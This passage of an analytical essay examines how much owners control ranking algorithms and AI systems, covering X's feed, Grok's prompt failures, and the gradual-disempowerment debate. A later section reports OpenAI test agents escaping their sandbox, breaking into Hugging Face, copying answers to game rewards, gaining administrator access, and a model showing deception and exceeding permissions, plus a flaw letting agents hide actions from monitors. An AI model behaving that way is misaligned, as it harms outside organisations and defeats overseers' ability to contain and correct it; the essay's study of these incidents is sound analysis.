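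The paid blue checkmark is their clearest example. In the 2023 code, a checkmark multiplied an author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everybody else, and anyone who disliked this could point to the line of code. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or sat in code that no longer ran. The checkmark had become an input to the ranking model, so it may raise or lower a post's score, and no line states by how much. The same update allowed Grok to label posts as "slop", "spam" or "low quality". The code contains filters that act on some of these labels but doesn't define them, because the judgement happens inside Grok.

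John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions were moving out of the understanding of "even the internal engineers". He also called the January release "redacted". Moore and Joyce's contrast between a black box and a hidden place helps to separate these two complaints. X could have disclosed the weights in January, since it did so in August. It still withholds the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking so that spammers cannot work round them, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. But it may be that nobody at X knows why Grok calls a particular post "slop". The owner's secrecy supports the owner-power view, while the fear of losing control could be supported only by decisions that the owner itself does not understand.

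### Changing anything changes everything

Even when engineers can change a learned system, they may not be able to change one part of it alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others, so if engineers add or remove an input, or change how one behaves, training will shift how much the model relies on the rest. The paper extends the point to training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment.

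Ladle's engineer could discover this by fixing the fault that penalises couriers who deliver uphill. Suppose a delivery really takes 3 minutes per kilometre plus one minute for every 10 metres of climb, and the average route climbs 10 metres per kilometre. A model with no data on climbs will learn 4 minutes per kilometre. Once the engineer adds climbs, training lowers that figure to 3, and the predicted time for a flat 5-kilometre trip falls from 20 minutes to 15. A courier by the river who takes 17 minutes was three minutes faster than the old prediction but is two minutes slower than the new one. He may lose his account next Sunday, though nobody changed the part of the program that deals with flat roads.

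The repair may also cause errors in software the engineer has never heard of. Perhaps the team that runs the customers' app had noticed that dinners delivered uphill came late, and had added five minutes to every delivery time it quoted for the hill. Those quotes are now five minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call such a team an undeclared consumer, because it uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Improving one part of a system can therefore make the whole worse if other parts had been adjusted to compensate for its mistakes.

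Their remedies include keeping models separate and combining only their results, and watching for sudden shifts in predictions. Google's use of RankBrain on only a short list of results partly resembles the first remedy. X instead uses a single transformer, so it no longer has to maintain thousands of inputs, but it has fewer parts to isolate. Entangled systems can still be repaired, but more slowly, because every fix requires testing everything else, and a firm in a hurry may skip those tests.

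Facebook had a similar problem with its data. In April 2022 Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai of Motherboard published a leaked memo that privacy engineers on the company's advertising side had written the year before. The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared users' information to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that, at a court hearing that March, a senior Facebook engineer had said he doubted any single person could state where the company kept everything it held on a user.

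Facebook replied that the memo did not describe its many processes for complying with privacy law and so did not show that it broke the law. The engineers also wanted money and staff for a large rebuilding project, which gave them a reason to make the problems look bad. Even so, they were describing their employer's systems to their own managers, and the admission was unflattering to Facebook.

The memo is good evidence that Facebook had lost the ability to keep track of its data. But Facebook also severely cut the visibility of news during the same period, so it still controlled the feed in at least one respect. The data problem came mainly from teams copying data into shared stores for years without recording where it came from or what they could use it for, not from neural networks. Better records would have prevented the problem, though by 2021 reconstructing them would have taken a lot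 of work.

### The doctor and the unexplained drug

Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies a patient's mood. A doctor can nevertheless control the treatment. She knows from trials what to expect, and blood tests show whether the patient has too little or too much. The usual target is around 0.6 to 0.8 millimoles per litre, and poisoning becomes likely above about 1.5. If the level climbs, she lowers the dose. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she has a plausible goal and a working control loop, and neither requires an explanation of how the drug works.

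The same is true of much of what platforms do with learned models. X can raise the weight on replies, watch the effect on 1 per cent of users and reverse the change by the evening. Anyone who argues that X cannot control Phoenix because nobody understands it has to explain why the doctor's case is different.

There are exceptions, including with lithium. Trials measure its average effects, but an ordinary dose can poison a patient with damaged kidneys. Tests of a recommender also measure averages. If a new model fails completely for the one user in a thousand who reads a small language, overall engagement drops by about 0.1 per cent. The engineers could easily mistake that drop for chance and leave the fault unrepaired.

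Conditions also change after the trials. Dehydration in a heatwave can raise the level of lithium in a patient's blood, and so can ibuprofen. Doctors can warn patients about this because they know the kidneys remove lithium from the blood, even if they don't fully understand what it does in the brain. An engineer without even that partial understanding of a model finds out which changes make it fail only when they happen. Zillow's forecasts failed this way in 2021, when the housing market stopped resembling the past.

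Side effects that nobody measures are even harder to notice. Doctors test the thyroids of people on lithium because someone connected earlier patients' thyroid trouble to the drug. A platform that counts clicks, visits and reports, but never asks whether people sleep worse, can't notice if they do. Understanding the model better would not always help. Facebook's staff chose every point value in their 2018 formula and still did not see at first that it was rewarding anger.

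The comparison with lithium makes platforms look better than they should, because past tests of a feed predict future results less well than past drug trials do. Lithium doesn't change, so old trials still apply, but a model that trains continuously on its users may have changed since its last test. Publishers and spammers also adapt to a feed, as the Polish party did, while a pill doesn't attract people who study how to exploit it.

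A firm can understand its system less and still have as much control over the things it measures often and can quickly reverse. But it has less control where the first sign of trouble is the harm itself, as with a rare kind of user or a sudden change in the world. The more a firm relies on averages, the more likely it is to miss such harms.

### Looking inside, or testing from outside

Researchers have begun to recover some of the lost understanding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues (2025) applied a method from chatbot research to a transformer that recommends the next item from a user's history. They trained a second, simpler network to re-express the transformer's internal numbers as a longer list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, which makes each more likely to match something a person would recognise,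 such as a genre. These features were easier to interpret than the original numbers, and the researchers could change what the model recommended by turning a feature up or down.

If the method works on a system like Phoenix, engineers would have something closer to Google's adjustable signals, inside a model that nobody designed signal by signal. Whether it will work is very uncertain, because research models are much smaller than X's and learn from tidier data. A feature for horror films is also easier to name than whatever makes a stranger want to reply to a post, and a name is only the researchers' summary of the examples they looked at.

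Bekavac and Mayer suggest a less ambitious test for the blue checkmark. A researcher with access to the ranking model could score the same post twice, once with the author marked as verified and once without, and repeat this for many posts. The average difference would show how much a subscription raises a post's score, even if nobody learned why. The August release makes such tests easier because outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said in a TechCrunch interview quoted on Slashdot. But they will mostly have to use the synthetic data X supplies with it, and tests on invented users may miss the rare cases where understanding matters most.

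## When owners try to steer and miss

An engineer at X can work out how a new weight would reorder today's posts and try it on a few users first. Owners do not always take that much care, and with some systems they can't. Steering a system means getting the intended change without large unintended ones. This requires more than control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because an owner can reliably reach a goal while damaging something else. Suppose Ladle's owner wants 96 per cent of meals to arrive on time instead of 93, and her engineer achieves this by having the software refuse every order from the hill. She controls her delivery times, but she has steered badly because customers on the hill can no longer order.

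Some systems are harder to steer than others. The feed on Twitter, later X, ranks other people's posts. Grok, a chatbot under the same owner, writes its own posts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents that could act on other people's computers, so it had the least chance of listing in advance what its system might do.

### Musk's posts, multiplied by 1,000

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and fired many of its top executives. The product changed little at first, so the months after the sale help show how much influence a new owner had.

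During the Super Bowl in February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views and Musk's a little more than 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night and about 80 people worked on the problem until Monday. His deputies had told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it. The engineers had some real causes to investigate, since many users had blocked or muted Musk and, by some internal estimates, his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. But they made a change that did not depend on finding the cause. They multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed.

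An invented example shows how crude the multiplier of 1,000 was. Suppose that, for a viewer who cares little about Musk, his post scores 0.02 and the quarrel about parking permits scores 0.79. Multiplying Musk's score by 40 would be enough to put his post first. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives 20, which puts nearly everything he writes above nearly everything else. Users opened the app on Monday to find a dozen or more of his posts and replies.

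Musk promised adjustments, and by Tuesday the engineers had reduced the factor but not removed it. He called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports figures that Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology collected from Twitter's own data service. Musk's view count rose by 737 per cent in the hours of the reported change, and his daily views nearly tripled. The figures support the claim of a large boost, but they cannot confirm the factor of 1,000.

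The mistake did users little harm and lasted only a day or so. The threats to staff may have done more lasting damage. A week earlier, Platformer reports, Musk had fired a senior engineer who told him that his posts were getting fewer views partly because people had lost interest in him. An owner who wants to steer an algorithm needs staff to report unwelcome results, and the remaining engineers now had a good reason not to.

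### What else changed on Twitter

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) covers the same days and shows how unevenly the owner's wishes reached the feed. Its data, collected from 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023, include each user's ranked feed and the chronological feed they would have seen at the same moment. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The president's official account, the next most widely seen, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones. The boost probably explains some of Musk's gain, but these data can't show how much.

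By contrast, Efstratiou and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed gave accounts that paid for a blue checkmark no measurable gain in visibility over unverified ones, although the code Twitter published a month later boosted paying accounts. They think it highly likely that the feed they studied ran on the same or very similar code. If so, the boost that Musk's company wrote into the code made little difference to what people saw. The sample is small, and the study describes what users saw without establishing causes.

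Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranked feed than left-leaning ones. The difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for verification, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. Musk may therefore have changed who was seen partly by using the site, without ordering anything. The ranked feed also favored the right before he owned Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on an unranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

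A later experiment tested whether the feed changes what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed in 2023. The experiment included 4,965 users and lasted about seven weeks, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people supported.

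Moving people the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, changed little. Users of the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. So even an owner who regretted this effect could not reverse it by switching off the algorithm. The experiment does not show whether Musk wanted the effect, and a feed optimized only for replies and reposts might have produced it too.

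Musk had said he wanted fewer automated accounts, or bots. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) compared accounts before and after he bought Twitter. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, bot scores, which are software estimates of how automated an account looks, had risen, and so had hate speech. The study covers only the first months, when Musk was also changing the rules and losing staff. Still, he could raise his own reach overnight, but to reduce the number of bots he had to change the behaviour of people who did not work for him.

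### Grok's instructions

A company can change a chatbot faster by editing its system prompt, a text that the software places before every conversation, than by retraining it. The edit may take a minute. But nobody can calculate the effect of a new sentence the way an engineer can calculate the effect of changing a weight, because the sentence's effect depends on how the model combines it with whatever a user has written.

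Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it on X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. The change was meant for one subject but affected conversations about many others. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

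At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made another change to Grok. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that Grok went on to praise Adolf Hitler and to suggest that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. According to xAI, the update had accidentally restored old instructions that made Grok copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. An instruction to match the other person's tone that suits a reply to a holiday photograph can produce extremist content in a reply to an admirer of Hitler.

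xAI's account appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, which means until about three in the afternoon of 8 July. The company noticed undesired responses that morning, so at least three hours passed before it took the bot offline. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. If the monitoring team promised in May was at work that night, it either missed the posts or could not stop them.

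The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions may have been the trigger, but a few lines of text cannot teach a model to write Nazi propaganda. The model must already have been able to write it, and training had not made it refuse reliably. Deleting the lines removed the trigger but left that ability in place.

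xAI wanted a chatbot that sounded more human, and for most conversations it may have got one. The people whom Grok insulted paid for the rest, along with users who lost the service while xAI repaired it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the most they could do, it turned off its products' usual safeguards and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

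OpenAI could have acted earlier. The dates come from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents under test reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
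| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part in the incident public |

Fifty-four days passed between the first sighting and the detection that led to a response. By then, Hugging Face's own staff and software had stopped the activity on its servers. The agents had run code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents were also getting into OpenAI's systems, where they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

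OpenAI had partly trained its models to behave this way. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use failed. In one case, an agent got hold of the program it was meant to recreate and copied the answer. The reward was a proxy for skill, but the agent received the same reward as if it had recreated the program itself.

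Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that might have changed the outcome on 27 June. The largest training run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

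In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, and restarted on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

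### A release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also tried to change what its models would do when they had the chance. It simulated the July test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so the results are weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, but the difference is large.

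The improvement did not fully carry over to the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes exceeded its permissions. In late September OpenAI shelved the release planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that the new model wrote better and was less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between staying within boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. Training a model to persist may therefore make it more likely to overstep, though OpenAI was still looking for the cause. This time OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model, so the consequences fell mainly on the company.

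### Whether stopping is enough

None of these systems prevented its owner from acting. Musk's engineers lowered the factor, xAI took Grok offline and OpenAI halted its runs. Supporters of the owner-power view can fairly say that the owners chose when to end each episode, and that people's choices led to each one. Musk demanded the boost. Someone at OpenAI chose to run a hacking test without the usual safeguards, and someone else looked at an alert and let the test continue. On this view, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by being more careful.

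The reply fits Hugging Face least well, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own servers before OpenAI found out about it. The reply also barely addresses how precisely an owner can correct a system. xAI had to take Grok offline for everyone because it was answering some people badly. OpenAI stopped work unrelated to the break-in because it could not tell at first which runs were safe. It also withheld a whole model over two kinds of behaviour. In Ashby's terms, these owners had too few responses for the problems they faced. The Twitter boost was an exception, because engineers could correct it by lowering a number.

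The September escape matters more for the loss-of-control view than the July one, because by then OpenAI knew its agents could get out and had spent weeks on expensive work to prevent it. It failed at least once more, but it repaired the new fault and resumed training, so it still had options besides shutting the agents down. It is uncertain how good the repairs are. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

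An owner who can always stop a system may still stop it too late to protect other people. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which a company of its size can afford. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations did not help set up the tests and could not switch the agents off.

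## Whether competition leaves owners free to choose

OpenAI could halt its training runs, but its rivals could continue theirs. On the competition view, this is why an off switch gives an owner so little freedom. She can turn her system off for a few weeks, but if she leaves it off for long, customers and investors will move to a firm that kept its system running.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitive pressure could take control away from everybody, including owners. They say economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI makes people less necessary, firms and governments that keep people in their decisions will lose ground to those that do not. As people lose economic influence, they will find it harder to defend their political and cultural influence, and vice versa.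 They could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, even if no AI tries to seize power. Making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this.

Critics have attacked every step of the argument.

### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' less visible dependence on people matters more. A café sells the coffee people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has been about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Governments that live on oil revenue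 depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

The economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking when humans were ever in control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He grants that nobody ever controlled the whole world, and he thinks institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want. But he says that when an institution failed badly enough, people could stop working for it, rebel or replace it. He expects them to lose that last resort, which has limited how bad things can get.

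The oil states are weaker evidence than they seem. Norway earns a lot from oil, yet its government still answers to voters, probably because the country was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions that developed while people were needed may last after people are no longer needed, at least for a while.

### Income without work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it might do the new work too, though nobody has yet seen an economy where it does.

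In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, Tom Davidson argues that people would have income even without wages, because they own the companies and would receive the profits, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. He also doubts that competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner can compete just as hard by letting her AI systems make money for her unsupervised. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital.

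Kulveit and colleagues are less reassured by taxes. If a government taxes the profits of AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. Davidson suggests that the state could instead give each person a one-time sum that they must invest, spending only the returns. That would remove the need for yearly payments, though a later government could still change the law.

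*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to give AI agents a corporate form, accepts that AI systems may come to control a large part of the economy. It relies on politics as the safeguard, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, much as the Ming emperors came to rely on their secretaries' drafts.

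People could also grow richer while losing influence. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units of income, of which people receive 90 and businesses run by and for AI systems keep 10. Some years later it produces 1,000, of which people receive 200. They can now buy more than twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but the amount of land has not grown. If people and the AI-run businesses spend the same share of their income on land, people could once buy 90 of every 100 plots and can now buy 20. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities.

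### The firm that keeps its clerk

Ladle could pay a clerk to approve every order. A rival without a clerk would have lower costs and work slightly faster. Kulveit and colleagues think this difference will grow, because AI systems work without rest and a firm can copy them for the price of the computing power. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until those firms can't compete at all. States face the same pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 article on the history of states, in which MacInnes and co-authors write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

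Davidson asks how strong the pressure is, which affects how well a firm that resists it can hold its share of the market. Suppose two delivery firms start with equal sales and only one keeps its clerks. If the other firm's sales grow 2 per cent a year relative to those of the firm with clerks, the firm with clerks still has 45 per cent of their combined sales after ten years. If the difference is 20 per cent a year, it has 14 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues describe the direction of the pressure in detail but do not estimate its size.

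Davidson also doubts that owners give up control when they stop checking individual decisions. If an AI system reliably serves a person's interests and makes better decisions than she would, she may get more of what she wants by leaving it alone, as a shepherd does with his dog. Mowshowitz answers with a premise he thinks the paper leaves unstated, which is that owners will also let their systems gather resources and pursue a goal on their own, because a system that has to wait for its owner loses to one that does not. Such a system might keep pursuing the goal long after its owner wanted it to stop.

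If the danger became plain, the people in charge could agree to stop. Davidson points out that there are only a few leading countries and large AI companies, so dozens of people might be enough to reach an agreement. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Mowshowitz is pessimistic because governments and firms have not managed to agree to pause AI development, and he thinks limits on its use would be much harder to agree on.

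Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. Hundreds of people make the decisions, they distrust one another, and many have adopted beliefs that make handing over power seem right. No country can verify that another's AI will keep its word without inspecting how that AI was made, and no country will let a foreign AI inspect its own AI. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

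### Money, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues say that the connections between firms, governments and public opinion can do damage, although people usually expect governments to restrain firms and public opinion to restrain governments. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to win favourable laws and make the public more comfortable with AI, and so earn more.

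Culture has had its own safeguard, because a belief that killed or impoverished everyone who held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas, an idea could survive without keeping its human followers alive. Davidson accepts this point and considers it one of the best in the paper, but he expects people to keep choosing what they read and watch, and to copy those who are visibly doing well. That reply assumes that people's tastes are their own, but an industry that produces most of what they read and watch also shapes what they want next.

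Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* In such scenarios, he argues, feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Yet people have often organised against technologies and the firms behind them. He also expects them to react before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

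As Jedlička notes, Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, but they do discuss resistance through taxes, regulation and cultural norms that favour human decisions. They expect most of these measures to work only temporarily, because each one costs money and rewards whoever evades it. They also fear that a state with automated police could stop a protest before it began. Whether opposition works may therefore depend on when it starts. Union stewards, tribunals and data protection regulators can still act, as the tribunal did in Umair Ayyub's case.

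Davidson thinks a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond later, with better tools. Mowshowitz replies that "gradual" might mean a few years, and that the last good chance to act could pass long before people noticed much harm.

### Old wealth under a new name

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of the argument are about other, more familiar worries. Some assume that AI systems don't do what people want, while others end with a small group of capital owners, executives and officials holding nearly all the power. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies would lose control. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems faithfully serve the people they work for, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

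Defenders reply that nominal owners do not always keep real control. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but he has no say over the rates. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. However, British kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which hardly resembles a gradual loss that nobody notices. The aristocrats are a better comparison, but they lost influence to other people.

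The charge is fair about who ends up with power, at least at first. A courier who can't earn a living is in the same position whether forty people control the economy or none do. But the cause of the concentration is new. Rich people in the past needed workers, and workers could use that need to bargain. Davidson himself says that an elite that lets markets run, without plotting to seize anything, would be an important and different route to concentrated power. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether competition among the last few people at the top would force them to give up control too.

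### How tightly rivals bind an owner today

The same question arises on a smaller scale whenever an owner says she had no choice. Facebook, for example, could point to the visits it lost in its "bad for the world" test, which might have gone to a competitor.

The rise of TikTok is better evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2022 Meta reported that Facebook had lost daily users for the first time, and Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Zuckerberg told investors that apps like TikTok were growing very quickly. Meta was already pushing short videos, although they earned less from advertising than the posts they displaced. In July he said that about 15 per cent of what people saw in the Facebook feed came from accounts they did not follow, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. Meta probably feared TikTok, since it was remaking its main product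 at a short-term loss. It still had some choice about the pace, because Instagram temporarily reduced its recommendations that same week after users complained.

Heads of AI laboratories have described a similar bind. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

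Their position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement but both do worse if neither keeps it. Suppose that two laboratories each get 3 points a year if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a laboratory gains a point that year by racing. But if the rival responds by racing in every later year, a laboratory that cheats gets 4 points in the first year and 2 in each year after that. After three years it has 8 points, while it would have had 9 if both had kept the agreement. This reason to keep the agreement holds only if each laboratory can tell whether the other is cheating, and outside evaluators would help with that.

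ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave Meta's own delay as an example.

His company's history partly supports him. On 31 January 2018 he told investors that changes to Facebook, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent there by roughly 50 million hours a day, or a little over two minutes for each of its about 1.4 billion daily users. Its revenue still grew by 37 per cent that year. The decision was partly an investment, because Facebook hoped that people would eventually comment more and stay longer. But it still shows that the company could give up a lot of use for a purpose its chief executive cared about.

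Zuckerberg also has more freedom than most chief executives. Some of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't dismiss him for missing a target. In 2022 Meta's division for virtual reality and related products lost $13.7 billion, and he kept funding it against the wishes of some investors. The advertising managers at Google who worried about a quarterly quota had no such protection.

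Laboratories have also slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both firms survived, but a pause of a few weeks is a weak test of competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that people may be free for a time to make uncompetitive choices while economic and military rivalry still limits larger-scale outcomes. Facebook displaced MySpace within a few years, so a firm that feels secure this quarter may still have good reason to worry about the next ten years.

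### Survival, profit and ambition

An owner who blames competition for a decision may mean that changing it would put her out of business, reduce her earnings, or make her give up a plan. Suppose Ladle's owner wants a person to investigate before the software closes any courier's account, at a cost of €60,000 a year. Whether she can afford this depends on which of the three applies.

| What holds her back | Yearly profit before | Yearly profit after | What she would give up |
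|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | €40,000 | −€20,000 | The firm, once her savings run out |
| Profit | €500,000 | €440,000 | €60,000 a year |
| Ambition | €500,000 | €440,000 | Opening in a second city this year, which needs €480,000 |

In each case the owner can truthfully say that having the investigator would put her at a disadvantage against rivals without one. But the market leaves her no lasting choice only in the first case. In the others she chooses the money or the second city over fair treatment for the couriers, though she may have good reasons.

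Ladle may start out wanting to expand and end up needing to, because a rival that opens in the second city first may use its size to undercut Ladle at home. A laboratory that spends more than it earns is even more exposed, because its investors may stop funding it if it falls behind. This makes the laboratories' claim to be trapped more plausible than a similar claim from Meta or Google, which make large profits. But the people who run the laboratories also want to be first, and an outsider can't easily tell how much they are driven by that wish and how much by fear that the laboratory will fail. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, suspects that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about how much control they have over it.

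### When "the market made us" is an excuse

A manager can hide a decision by blaming the market as easily as by blaming the software. But the claim about the market is harder to dismiss, because competitors sometimes do ruin careful firms. A few kinds of evidence can help show whether competition forced the decision.

Records from before a decision are the most useful evidence of whether competition forced it, because a firm that feared its rivals should have estimated how many customers it would lose to them. Reporters who described Facebook's summary of its "bad for the world" test mentioned no such estimate. When people open Facebook less, that helps a competitor only if they use a rival service such as TikTok instead.

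If competition causes the harm, firms with weak rivals should cause less of it. Google dominated search in 2019, yet quotas and investors' expectations still pushed its managers to seek more searches. Executives can create that kind of pressure themselves by promising growth, as Ladle's owner would by making a promise to her lender.

A law requiring all delivery companies to investigate before closing an account would remove the disadvantage that Ladle's owner complains of. If she campaigned against it, she would show that she objects to the cost of investigating even when her competitors bear it too. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect their future profits.

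By this test, the laboratory heads who asked for a joint slowdown have a stronger case that competition traps them than executives who ask to be left alone. But a slowdown could also protect today's leaders from newcomers, so the request doesn't establish their motives. Their case would be more convincing if they accepted a limit that made them lose their lead.

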